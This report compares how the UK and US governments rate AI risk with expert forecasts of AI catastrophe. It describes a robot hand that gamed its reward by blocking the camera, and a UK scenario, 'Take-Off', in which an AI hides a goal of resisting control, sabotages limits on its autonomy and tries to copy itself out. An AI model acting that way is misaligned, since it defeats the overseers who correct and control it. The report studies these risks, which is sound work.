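# Government ratings of AI risk and expert estimates of AI catastrophe

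## What governments rate and what forecasters estimate

A national risk register is a government's published list of the most serious risks to its country, each scored for likelihood and impact. The UK's July 2026 edition covers 95 risks, including a pandemic, a nationwide power failure, the loss of drinking water and a nuclear miscalculation between other states, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). No entry covers a catastrophe caused by AI. A few weeks earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs large forecasting surveys, had asked a panel of AI experts about that possibility. The median expert estimated a 10% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI advances rapidly, and a 2% chance if it advances slowly (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

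British risk planning covers AI, but outside the scored list. The UK government separates acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack, from chronic risks, which wear down the economy, security or way of life over many years. It counts AI as chronic, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance, and assesses it without a likelihood score in a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. Officials also consider how AI worsens acute risks, for example because it can automate a cyber attack and lower the skill an attacker needs. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems. In his written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) pointed to AI's existing status as a chronic risk. The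 July edition of the register kept that arrangement.

### What a score is for

Governments assess risks so that people can prepare for them. Government departments and local resilience forums, which bring together the emergency services and other local responders, use the British assessment to draw up response plans and build the capacity to carry them out, as the Royal Academy of Engineering explains in *Building resilience*, its review of the method. For each risk they work from a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version with highly unlikely extremes left out. In its *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), the UK government described these scenarios as "not a prediction of what is most likely to happen". The register covers a representative range of dangers rather than all of them, on the reasoning that a plan for mass casualties or a long power cut will work whatever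 the cause. Officials therefore choose scenarios for their usefulness to planners, and Jarvis similarly wrote of choosing the most appropriate scenarios for emergency preparedness. They could leave out a danger on those grounds even if they thought it fairly likely.

Assessments also help a government divide limited money and attention. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) takes one standard rule for this from ISO 31000, the international risk-management standard. The rule is to weight each impact by its likelihood. Taken literally, it gives great weight to rare but enormous disasters. A 1% chance of 80 million deaths counts for as much as the certain loss of 800,000 people. A five-point impact scale cannot show differences in size this large. In the 2026 register, a loss of drinking water already scores 5 for impact, the maximum, so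 an event that killed a tenth of the world's population could score no higher.

Forecasters, who do not have to plan for the event, estimate the chance that a defined event will happen by a defined date, so that the answer can be checked afterwards. They can also make comparisons that do not fit in a risk register. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people about the same catastrophe under slow and rapid AI progress to estimate how much risk the faster pace adds. The median answers for 2100 differ fivefold between the two scenarios.

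Each British likelihood score is based on a percentage. Departments estimate the chance that a scenario happens at least once within five years (two years for malicious acts) and then place it in one of five bands, so a 6% risk and a 24% risk both score 4. These percentages differ from the forecasters' mainly in the events and periods they cover. The UK government's 5–25% for a pandemic is the chance, over five years, of one particular scenario in which an unknown pathogen makes up to half the population ill. The institute's panel had to consider every route by which AI might kill a tenth of humanity over the rest of the century. British officials also exclude highly unlikely extremes before they start scoring, while the forecasters' question is entirely about those extremes.

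The forecasters' percentages are subjective probabilities, or degrees of belief. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts over three rounds in which participants could see each other's answers and revise their own. They warn that their figures summarise expert belief "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Probabilities are well calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Nobody can yet check this directly for AI catastrophe, because none has happened. Parts of the register have the same weakness. Officials have long records of floods, but they can hardly avoid relying on judgement to rate the risk of a nuclear miscalculation between other states.

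### Catastrophe, extinction and loss of control

Much of the apparent disagreement over AI risk comes from people attaching numbers to different events. The forecasting studies define a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which today would mean more than 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The US Congress gave no figure in its Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which refers to events that "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, written for the American government at RAND, a US policy research organisation, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) argue that deaths alone are too narrow a measure, since a breakdown of government and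 social order could be catastrophic with comparatively few of them. They also discuss a threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, which the influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 would have met. The review *Extinction of the human species* acknowledges that there is no single crisp definition.

Estimates depend heavily on how severe an event must be to count. In its survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely it was that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by the same year, the median expert gave 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. It would therefore be accurate to report from the same survey that experts think serious harm from AI is more likely than not, and that they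 think catastrophe is unlikely. The lower threshold also includes events that few people would call catastrophes. For example, a cyber attack could meet it by doing $100 billion of damage without killing anyone.

In the forecasting studies, extinction means a fall of the human population below 5,000. Willis and colleagues note that some writers require a population of zero, though the distinction probably matters little for forecasting. Existential risk is a more troublesome term. In the 2022 Act, Congress defined it only as the potential for human extinction. Most academic work follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who also included outcomes that permanently and drastically limit what humanity could become. Under his definition, billions of people could survive an existential catastrophe, for instance under a worldwide dictatorship that no one could ever overturn. Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts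 of existential catastrophe*, also rejects equating existential catastrophe with extinction. A war or plague that killed a tenth of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but it need not be an existential one if the survivors could rebuild. Two people with identical expectations about AI will therefore report different numbers if one is estimating the risk of extinction and the other is using Bostrom's wider definition.

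Loss of control is a different kind of term because it describes how things go wrong without specifying how much harm results. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use it for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They say this would require systems with the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and a deployment that gave them the access to do damage. Experts disagree about whether this will ever happen, and the harm in these scenarios ranges from limited damage to human extinction. An AI catastrophe could also happen without loss of control, if people deliberately used an obedient system to build a weapon. Loss of control and AI catastrophe therefore overlap only partly, and an estimate or register entry for one would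 not fully cover the other.

### Whose view a document represents

The documents on the government side are official to three degrees. The most official are a government's own ratings, such as those in the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of an internal assessment of the most serious risks facing the country. Departments are responsible for scoring the risks they own, so the register's figures are the government's.

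A government may instead commission an assessment without adopting its conclusions, as the United States did. The 2022 Act required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk, including risk from AI, and their staff turned to a research centre that RAND operates. Willis and colleagues state that their results do not necessarily reflect the opinion or policy of the Department of Homeland Security. They call the likelihood of an AI-enabled catastrophe "deeply uncertain", meaning that any probability is at best imprecise. That is the researchers' judgement, and the department has not presented it as the American government's rating of AI.

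The *International AI Safety Report* is even further from a government rating, because governments back it without agreeing to its contents. World leaders initiated it at a 2023 summit in Britain, more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, and Britain's AI Security Institute supplies part of its secretariat. The panel gives only technical feedback. Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the text, and they warn that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. In their scientific judgement, which commits no government to a position, the likelihood of loss of control is uncertain and its severity is potentially extreme.

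### A lower number and a missing number

A government can differ from forecasters by giving an AI risk a lower number than they give a comparable event, or by giving no number. If the number is lower, analysts can examine the disagreement by putting both figures over the same period, checking that they describe the same event, and asking which side has the better record. If there is no number to compare, analysts need to find out why officials made no estimate. The reason may be how officials sort risks, or a belief that the evidence is too weak to support a probability.

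Neither the British register nor the American assessment estimates the probability of an AI catastrophe, although Willis and colleagues at least give their reasons. The UK register puts AI in a category that receives no score, rather than in its lowest band, which means a less than 0.2% chance of happening in five years. The lack of an estimate in either document does not imply that officials consider the risk to be zero, or that they privately agree with the experts.

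Forecasters have not agreed on a single estimate that the government could be missing. In an earlier tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-run forecasts, put it at 0.38%. These figures come from *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, an article by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that works on such risks. Long debate between the groups did little to close this roughly eightfold gap. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* reports a far wider gap in a later project by the institute, in which concerned participants gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 and sceptical ones gave 0.12%. However, the organisers picked the 22 participants because they disagreed, so the gap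 does not represent opinion among forecasters generally.

The two camps are closer on some points than these figures suggest. Both groups in the tournament thought it about 90% likely that powerful AI would arrive by 2100. In the 2026 survey, the superforecasters thought the smaller harm event, with a threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion, was slightly more likely than the experts did (70% against 62%). The camps disagree mostly about whether harm would grow into a global catastrophe, and partly about how soon. 80,000 Hours reports that even the sceptics saw a 30% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years.

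## How national risk registers and threat lists place AI

Tracing how the British government assesses an ordinary risk, such as a flood, shows where an AI catastrophe could have entered the register. Britain is a useful example because it publishes its method along with its results, though it has done so in full only since 2023. According to the Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register*, that year's edition was the first to share the structure and method of the National Security Risk Assessment, the classified document on which the public register is based.

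### From a scenario to a score

An assessment begins with a danger that could substantially harm the country's safety, security or critical systems at national level. Officials consult experts inside and outside government to find candidates. Each risk has an owner, usually a department, which supplies the evidence and the scores. One danger can have several entries if its variants would do different damage or need different plans. For example, river, coastal and surface water flooding have separate entries. The UK government counts 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios of this kind in the 2026 edition.

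The owner then chooses a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is usually quite specific. For river flooding, it is a two-week event in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. Every later step applies to that one scenario, so an AI entry would need somebody to write one first.

The owner then estimates the likelihood. For accidents and natural hazards, this is the chance over five years, based on data, modelling and expert analysis. The Cabinet Office adopted this longer period in 2023 because it judged that officials could assess such risks with confidence that far ahead. It kept two years for malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyber attacks, because these threats change faster. For malicious risks, officials assess attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, then combine the three judgements into one percentage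 so that a terrorist attack and a storm can appear on the same chart.

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and gives example death tolls and financial costs for each impact score.

| Score | Likelihood: chance of the scenario | Impact: deaths | Impact: economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
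| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | more than 1,000 | tens of billions |

The likelihood bands widen by a factor of five at each step, and the top one starts as low as 25% because officials regard everything in the register as fairly unlikely. The UK government's 2026 guide labels the 5–25% band "High", but the same range is "highly unlikely" in the standard vocabulary of British intelligence analysts, which officials use when they score malicious risks. Verbal ratings of AI from different official sources therefore cannot be compared unless they come with percentages.

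Officials score the scenario's impact on seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the environment and international order. They combine these scores into one figure, which depends mainly on the most severe consequences. They look primarily at effects inside the UK, even when the event happens abroad. This helps to explain why, in the 2026 matrix, a nuclear miscalculation that does not involve Britain or its allies scores 4 for impact, one point below a loss of drinking water in the UK.

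The death thresholds also rise about fivefold at each step, and the highest is 1,000. If the scale continued at that rate, a disaster that killed a tenth of the British population, about 7 million people, would score 10. On the actual scale it scores 5, as does any disaster that kills more than 1,000 people.

Panels of experts from industry, charities, academia and government challenge the draft scores. Officials also give each score a confidence rating, and on the page for an individual risk they show the uncertainty as lines extending from its point on the matrix. Weak evidence alone therefore does not force them to leave a risk unscored, because they can publish a score and mark it as uncertain.

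In the public register, officials group some sensitive risks and print only the average score for each group, and they leave out a few highly sensitive areas. The classified assessment could therefore in principle include an AI scenario that does not appear in public. Officials could also add one without waiting for a full review, because since the January 2025 edition the UK government has run the classified assessment as a continuous process, reassessing risks more often as circumstances change.

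### Where AI appears in the 2026 register

Two risks in the 2026 matrix, a pandemic and a failure of water infrastructure, combine the highest impact score with a likelihood of 5–25%. BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), a commentary for business-continuity professionals, identifies them as the most severe risks now facing the country. Terrorist attacks in public places are more likely, at over 25%, and score 4 for impact. Cyber attacks on infrastructure have a likelihood of 5–25% and score 3 for impact.

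The UK government added seven risks to its National Risk Register in 2026, and four of them concern digital systems. Two are cyber attacks, one on water infrastructure and one on data infrastructure. The third is a disruption of data infrastructure with no attacker, and the fourth is a "digital resilience failure", which officials modelled on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024. The other three are interference in British democracy, serious disruption of the criminal justice system, and accidental damage to the gas transmission network. Some of the new cyber scenarios could in theory cause mass casualties (Infosecurity Magazine, *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, 2026). Defence Online (2026) links the update to AI making cyber attacks more sophisticated and more common.

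AI enters the scored register through entries for other risks, such as cyber attacks. At every update, the UK government requires each risk owner to show with evidence how chronic risks, including AI, interact with the owner's risk and make it worse. The score for a cyber attack therefore already includes whatever AI adds to it. Readers cannot separate out AI's share, and the scoring bands are so wide that this share could sometimes grow without changing the score.

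This arrangement can cover attackers' use of AI, but it has no obvious place for a disaster that starts with the AI system itself, because such a disaster would not worsen a risk already listed. Officials who wanted to add a loss-of-control scenario would first have to decide whether to assess it as an accident or a threat. For an accident, they would estimate the chance over five years from data and modelling, but there is little data on an event that has never happened. For a threat, they would judge intent, capability and vulnerability over two years.

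The threat procedure is the better fit. The International AI Safety Report gives capabilities, propensity and access as conditions for loss of control, and these correspond closely to the capability, intent and vulnerability that British officials already score for terrorists. Propensity would still be hard to judge, because analysts can study a terrorist group's past attacks and statements but the AI systems in question have not been built yet. The two-year horizon is also short for a danger that many experts place further off.

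In the written answer of February 2026, Jarvis also told Parliament that the UK technology department's AI risk register includes loss-of-control scenarios. That register is separate from the one local responders and businesses use for planning.

### What the Chronic Risks Analysis covers

The government last included chronic risks in the public register in 2020. It removed them from the next edition, in 2023, to make the document easier for emergency planners to use, and promised to handle chronic risks through a separate process. At the time, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, interpreted the plans as a shift from looking at likelihood alone to looking more broadly at preparedness. It wanted officials to also assess the country's vulnerability to acute risks.

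The new process produced the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which the UK government published in July 2025 and describes as its first dedicated assessment of medium- to long-term risks. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science wrote it. It covers 26 risks under seven themes: security, technology, geopolitics, the environment, society, biosecurity and the economy. Ministers intend to publish a new version before the end of the current Parliament.

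For each risk, officials first gathered published evidence and had academics and other departments challenge it. They then described how the risk might develop, using existing government scenarios or, where none existed, workshops. Finally, they mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another. The UK government says it gave no probabilities because chronic risks are systemic and enduring, which makes the traditional probabilistic method "less effective".

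That reason is persuasive for many of the 26. The population is already ageing, so there is no event whose likelihood anyone could usefully estimate, and much the same is true of gradual biodiversity loss. The reason also suits some effects of AI, such as slow changes in the kinds of jobs people do. It is much less persuasive for sudden disasters such as a cyber attack or the release of a pathogen, which either happen within five years or do not, whatever part AI plays in them.

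The government did not replace probability with another scale. It lists the 26 risks by theme without ranking them, so a reader cannot tell whether AI worries officials more than foodborne diseases or plant pests, which are on the same list. The chronic label does not by itself keep a subject off the matrix. Plant pests are a chronic risk, but the 2025 register also has scored entries for outbreaks of two particular pests, a plant-killing bacterium and a wood-boring beetle. Terrorism and cyber security are in both documents too.

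The UK government's four-page chapter on AI concentrates on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Most of it deals with harms that are already visible. Biased training data leads to unfair decisions, and attackers can corrupt a model by adding harmful data to its training set. Criminals use AI-generated text and images for fraud, disinformation and child sexual abuse material, and AI reduces the skill needed for hacking. On the economy, the chapter discusses automation, including the possibility that income tax receipts will fall if fewer people have jobs. It also covers privacy, copyright, global inequality and energy use.

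In the short term, officials expect AI-enabled disinformation to increase mistrust in government and the media, and easy access to AI, especially open-source models, to help less sophisticated malicious actors. The only longer-term uncertainties they name are how many jobs AI will displace or create, and whether competition for economic and military advantage will turn into an arms race that makes it harder for countries to agree on how to manage misuse.

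The chapter does not cover loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside human direction, and it does not mention mass deaths or extinction. Officials attribute harm to people who misuse AI, to biased or faulty outputs, and to economic and political change. They come closest to discussing loss of control in the opening definition, where they write that advances may outpace safety measures and that AI could bring serious and novel security risks. The mitigations they list include the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models and helps produce the International AI Safety Report, so the government had people who knew the subject.

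The chapter comes closest to addressing catastrophe in a diagram at its end, which links AI to two acute risks in the register, a cyber attack and a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. The second is included because someone may use frontier AI to design a biological weapon. In the 2026 matrix, a larger-scale attack of this sort has the maximum impact score and a lower likelihood than a pandemic. Officials do not say how much of that likelihood they attribute to AI.

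The analysis includes instructions for organisations running their own workshops on chronic risks. Participants should look up to 20 years ahead and beyond, and reject no idea as too improbable in the early stages. Facilitators should steer the discussion back if it becomes too utopian or dystopian, since the future will most likely be a mixture of good and bad. This is sensible advice for a firm planning its recruitment or cyber defences, but people who follow it are unlikely to spend long on an outcome that kills a tenth of humanity, even if they would give it a small chance when asked.

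### The American threat assessment

The law requires American intelligence agencies to give Congress a public account of threats every year. They write it in prose, without a risk matrix or rating scale. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence released the latest, the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), in March. Its stated focus is the most direct and serious threats, mainly over the coming year.

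ODNI's threat assessment begins with threats to American territory, in the order of drug trafficking and other organised crime, migration, terrorism, missile attack and the Arctic. A chapter on technological challenges follows, with AI ahead of quantum computing. The assessment then covers military conflict, space, cyber attacks and weapons of mass destruction, before a long survey by region. This order is only a rough guide to importance, because ODNI says it puts the homeland first and arranges the rest by type and geography. AI is not among the top concerns it names for the homeland in the coming year, which are organised crime, drugs, migration, Islamist ideology and terrorism, competition between major powers, and weapons of mass destruction.

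ODNI's section on AI takes up about a page and is mostly about competition. ODNI reports that China aims to displace the United States as the leader in AI by 2030, and it stresses the value of being able to make advanced chips at home. It also notes that armed forces have used AI in recent conflicts to help choose targets and speed up decisions. ODNI addresses the danger that AI itself might pose in two brief remarks. The first says it is essential that people keep control of AI and of how others use it. The second says that military and intelligence uses carry risks, and that careful engineering must reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before anyone deploys such systems widely. ODNI does not describe what a failure of control would look like or how much harm it could do.

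The document also gives no likelihood for these risks, in numbers or in words. Elsewhere in it, the agencies judge that cyber actors from several countries "almost certainly" will continue their attacks, and that China "probably" will keep seeking unification with Taiwan by means short of war. They also project that the number of missiles able to threaten American territory will rise from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, so the document's one-year focus cannot fully explain the missing estimate. A better explanation may be that the agencies can count launchers and observe test flights but have nothing similar to observe for loss of control.

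AI nonetheless has a far larger role in the 2026 US intelligence assessment than in those of the two previous years, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), though more as an influence on other threats than as a threat of its own. In 2024 the agencies warned that authoritarian governments might use AI for fake content, surveillance and repression, and officials discussed election interference at length at the accompanying Senate hearing. Defense One found no meaningful mention of election interference or disinformation in the 2026 assessment or at its hearing. Britain, by contrast, gave interference in democracy its own entry that year.

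The two governments also differ over cyber attacks, the main context in which AI appears in the British register. ODNI does not mention AI in its cyber section, even though Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, told senators at the hearing that extortionists had used an AI tool against governments, health services and religious institutions. The British register treats AI mainly as an aid to attackers, while ODNI treats it mainly as a technology over which the United States is competing with China. How prominently a threat list features AI is thus a poor measure of how likely the government behind it thinks an AI catastrophe is.

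### Scores for AI in other countries

In 2025 British officials put the accidental release of a hazardous pathogen from a laboratory, among other risks, in their lowest likelihood band. Few governments seem to score AI separately, so there is little evidence of whether officials who estimate its likelihood arrive at a figure that low or one closer to the experts'.

Ireland has published a narrower official assessment of AI. Its national cyber security centre, the NCSC (2026), examined what could go wrong when public bodies use AI systems, including large language models, in their daily work, and will use the results to revise its security guidance for those bodies. The assessment concerns the safety of the state's own computer systems, so even a high score for every risk would not show how Irish officials view the risk of a global catastrophe.

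Australia has no national risk assessment. An unofficial one put the chance of losing control of an AI system within the next five years at 10–20%, according to *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps*, an article in The Strategist, the journal of the think tank Australian Strategic Policy Institute. The article uses the British assessment as its benchmark, and on the British scale that chance would score 4 for likelihood, the same as a pandemic.

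The figure shows that an AI entry can follow the British form, with a defined period and a percentage, but it is weak evidence about how likely the event is. The Strategist attributes the figure partly to the technology industry's habit of moving fast and breaking things, and partly to nobody knowing what will happen if a company builds artificial general intelligence. That uncertainty is a good reason for concern, but it would normally lead to a much wider range than 10–20%. The figure is also for loss of control, not global catastrophe.

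## Government-commissioned reviews of AI catastrophe

Risk registers and threat lists mostly look one to five years ahead. Some governments have also written or paid for longer studies of whether AI could cause a catastrophe. The most systematic is the American assessment that RAND published in 2024.

### What Congress asked for

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022, and it is now part of Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code. The act lists severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and threats from "emerging technologies". The list does not name AI, but RAND's assessment covers AI as the emerging technology and includes synthetic biology under pandemics.

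The bill introduced in the U.S. Congress would have required the President to set up an interagency committee on these risks within 90 days. In the final version, Congress dropped the committee and told the homeland security and emergency chiefs to coordinate with more than a dozen other departments and agencies. They had a year to produce the first report and must produce another every ten years.

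Congress required each report to include expert estimates of the total global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, including its likelihood and consequences. It also required estimates for the most worrying individual threats, "where reasonably feasible and credible". On a plain reading, that qualification covers only the individual threats, so the department could omit an estimate for AI but still had to estimate the total.

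Willis and colleagues give no such total among their findings. They report that overall global catastrophic risk has been rising and will probably keep rising over the next decade. They worked from published, unclassified research found through structured searches of academic databases, so any expert estimates in the assessment come from earlier studies.

### AI beside five other hazards

The assessment opens with a table of the six hazards. In shortened form, its entries on likelihood and evidence are these:

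| Hazard | Likelihood | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | City-sized devastation about every 100 years, country-sized every 100,000, global every 10 million | Geological record and astronomical observations |
| Supervolcano | About once every 15,000 years | Clear proof that such eruptions happen; gaps in the record and doubts about global effects |
| Climate change | Warming of 2°C likely; more than 4°C under 1% | Good temperature predictions for the near term, weaker for later decades |
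| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
| Pandemic | No figure; human behaviour makes one more likely | Strong for natural pandemics, thin for laboratory accidents and engineered pathogens |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain"; depends on human decisions about safety and use | Little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling |

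The supervolcano figure works out to a chance of about 0.2% over the 30 years that Congress specified, and the figure for a globally devastating asteroid to about 3 in a million. Willis and colleagues conclude that only these two hazards are understood well enough to estimate, and that both are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They consider a reliable assessment impossible for AI, and also for nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, which governments have studied for decades.

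However, they treat the four differently. For nuclear war they collect other people's estimates, including the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 (8% from domain experts, 4% from superforecasters), and they put the full range of estimates for a nuclear war in the summary table. Their AI chapter also contains published estimates. In surveys in 2016 and 2022, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad", and a similar survey in 2019 produced 2%. A study of 80 people, 32 of whom had AI expertise, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5%.

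The summary table omits all of these figures, so anyone who reads only the summary will not learn that they exist. There are reasons to omit them, since there is wide disagreement behind the medians and the surveys asked about the long run, with no date, rather than the next 30 years. But the nuclear estimates are hardly more precise, as they range from almost nothing to over 80% and cover a century.

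### The argument of the AI chapter

Willis and colleagues regard AI as fundamentally different from other hazards, such as asteroids and pandemics, because it has no physical effect of its own and instead makes existing dangers worse. People who want to cause a catastrophe could use AI to help them. AI could also influence critical systems in ways that conflict with human goals, often because its designers rewarded something slightly different from what they wanted. In one experiment the chapter describes, researchers trained a robot hand to grab a ball by rewarding it whenever a human observer thought it had succeeded. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which made it look as if it had grabbed the ball.

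The chapter applies this idea to each danger. The researchers think the least likely way for AI to cause nuclear war is for a badly designed system to accidentally set off a weapon. They think AI is much more likely to mislead people, for example by falsely reporting an attack. On biological and chemical weapons, they describe how scientists reversed a drug-discovery model to search for toxic molecules, but add that an attacker would still have to make the molecule, which is difficult.

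They conclude overall that there is "simply inadequate evidence" that AI's added effects would lead to global catastrophe within 30 years. This is hard to reconcile with their judgment that people are about as likely to cause a global environmental catastrophe by using AI as without it, a likelihood they say "seems high as it is".

They deal separately with the scenario that most worries AI-risk researchers, in which AI systems become far more capable than people and take power from them. They call its likelihood over a period such as 100 years unknowable, but write that for the next 30 years there is "no compelling evidence that such a scenario could occur". They also object that nobody has explained how a highly capable system, even one outside human control, would cause a global catastrophe, and they consider such scenarios to still be thought exercises in philosophical circles.

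This is the closest the assessment comes to a low rating for AI, and the support for it is weak. The researchers cite two works here, one about AI consciousness and one that questions whether language models gain new abilities suddenly as they grow. Neither subject settles how capable AI systems will be in the 2050s. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the researchers' judgement that the risk is deeply uncertain. If analysts lack good models of how a danger would develop, the absence of compelling evidence for it gives them little reason to think it improbable.

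The assessment is also inconsistent about whether the risk is growing. In the summary, the researchers say uncertainty makes it hard to determine how far AI risk is changing. In the AI chapter, they say the risk will continue to grow over the next decade, and a table in the final chapter marks it as increasing.

### What followed in Washington

Once the assessment is done, Congress requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to add an annex to each federal emergency operations plan with a strategy for keeping civilians alive after a catastrophe. Under the U.S. Code, the planners must assume that the catastrophe has knocked out several levels of critical infrastructure, largely disabled state and local government, and left the armed forces unable to help much. The emergency agency must lead an exercise to test the strategy within a year of the annex being added, and the Secretary must report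 the results to Congress within another year.

Neither the department nor Congress appears to have published anything resulting from these steps. Officials may have done some of the work privately, since emergency plans are often sensitive.

The assessment would have given emergency planners little to use on AI anyway. For each hazard, the researchers list ways to make the event less likely, interrupt it, limit the damage and recover. For AI, their suggestions include human oversight of high-risk decisions, the ability to roll systems back, and a pause in development until safety protocols exist. They leave the entry for limiting the damage blank and mark response and recovery "not applicable" because it is too uncertain how AI could cause a catastrophe. AI is the only one of the six hazards with no suggestions under either heading. This partly explains why an emergency agency might set AI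 aside, though the annex Congress required is meant to work whatever caused the collapse.

Later work in Congress has been narrower. *House Report 119-373* concerns the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, a bill about terrorists' use of AI tools such as chatbots and image generators. The bill covers malicious use of AI, one of the routes that RAND described, but not failures of the AI systems themselves.

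### Two British papers, three years apart

Britain's Government Office for Science has written two reviews of the future of AI. The first, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, dates from the months before the international AI safety summit Britain hosted in November 2023. Officials consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future AI that was misaligned, misused or poorly controlled. They added that many experts thought this highly unlikely, because AI systems would have to outpace safety measures, gain control of critical systems and avoid being switched off.

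The first half of this conclusion commits the office to very little, because few dangers from a future technology can be ruled out. The second half is more informative, but how much more depends on the meaning of "highly unlikely". An ordinary reader might take it to mean well under 1%, while British intelligence analysts would mean something like the register's 5–25% band. The UK government's paper gives no percentage for the phrase and no count of the experts who held the view. The phrase could therefore fit the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100 or a figure many times larger.

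The office was sceptical of more precise estimates. Officials said quantitative forecasting is limited and often overestimates or underestimates technological progress. They noted that surveys of AI experts use different questions and can suffer from small samples, poor design and selection bias. Their own experts' estimates for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks, ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. They also pointed out that many of the people who predicted it would arrive soon had a commercial interest in it.

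A companion paper for the same summit, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, weighed these dangers differently. It reviewed several risks from advanced AI and acknowledged that some experts thought some of them overstated. It said the overarching risk was a loss of trust in the technology, which would permanently deny people its benefits. Like the main review, it carried a statement that it was not government policy.

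The second review, *AI Scenarios 2030*, was published on 15 June 2026, a few weeks before the new National Risk Register. The Government Office for Science produced it with the AI Security Institute and the technology department. One of its key findings is that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". Officials no longer add that many experts consider this highly unlikely.

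The office cites figures from the research organisation METR on the longest software tasks that leading AI systems could complete about half the time. These grew from tasks that take people roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to tasks that take them 12 hours in February 2026. RAND published its judgement about the next 30 years near the start of that period, before most of this increase. The office warns that the tests cover software and do not show equal ability at messier kinds of work.

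The new finding is conditional, because the scenarios leave out any action by the British government so that departments can test policies against them. A forecaster estimating the chance of a catastrophe has to allow for what governments will do to prevent it, so someone could accept the office's finding and still give a low probability if they assume governments will intervene in time.

Officials started from six uncertain factors, such as how capable AI systems are, how secure they are and how far countries cooperate. They scored each factor from 1 to 5 and combined the scores into five consistent scenarios for 2030. In the mildest, Slow Burn, progress slows and defences mostly keep pace with attackers. In the most extreme, Take-Off, AI systems outperform human experts at virtually all mental tasks from 2029, and a race between the United States and China leads both to neglect safety.

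During training, the leading system in Take-Off picked up a goal of resisting human control, and its developers did not notice. It hides this goal, quietly sabotages work that might limit its autonomy, and already runs critical systems. A leaked memo suggests it tried to copy itself to an outside server. These events closely match the three conditions for an existential threat that the office had set out in 2023. In the outlook to 2040, officials describe how such a system might keep or extend its power through cyber attacks, dangerous science or persuading powerful people, and they accept that the most extreme result could be an existential threat. The British scenario partly answers the complaint by RAND's researchers that nobody could say what a highly capable AI would do to cause a catastrophe.

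The office says that no known method makes AI systems reliably act as their operators intend, and that spending on AI capabilities may be more than 100 times spending on research into that problem. It therefore expects AI to reach human-level ability in dangerous fields such as hacking before anyone has a robust solution. Severe trouble is also possible without rapid progress. Rogue systems are among the new threats in Open Frontier, a scenario in which progress slows but capable AI becomes widely available.

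The 2026 paper covers AI catastrophe much more fully than the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, but it is no easier to compare with a forecast because officials put likelihoods outside its scope. They describe the scenarios as deliberately "stretching" and expect the real future to mix elements of several. The paper's scores from 1 to 5 describe what happens in each scenario and are unrelated to the register's likelihood scores.

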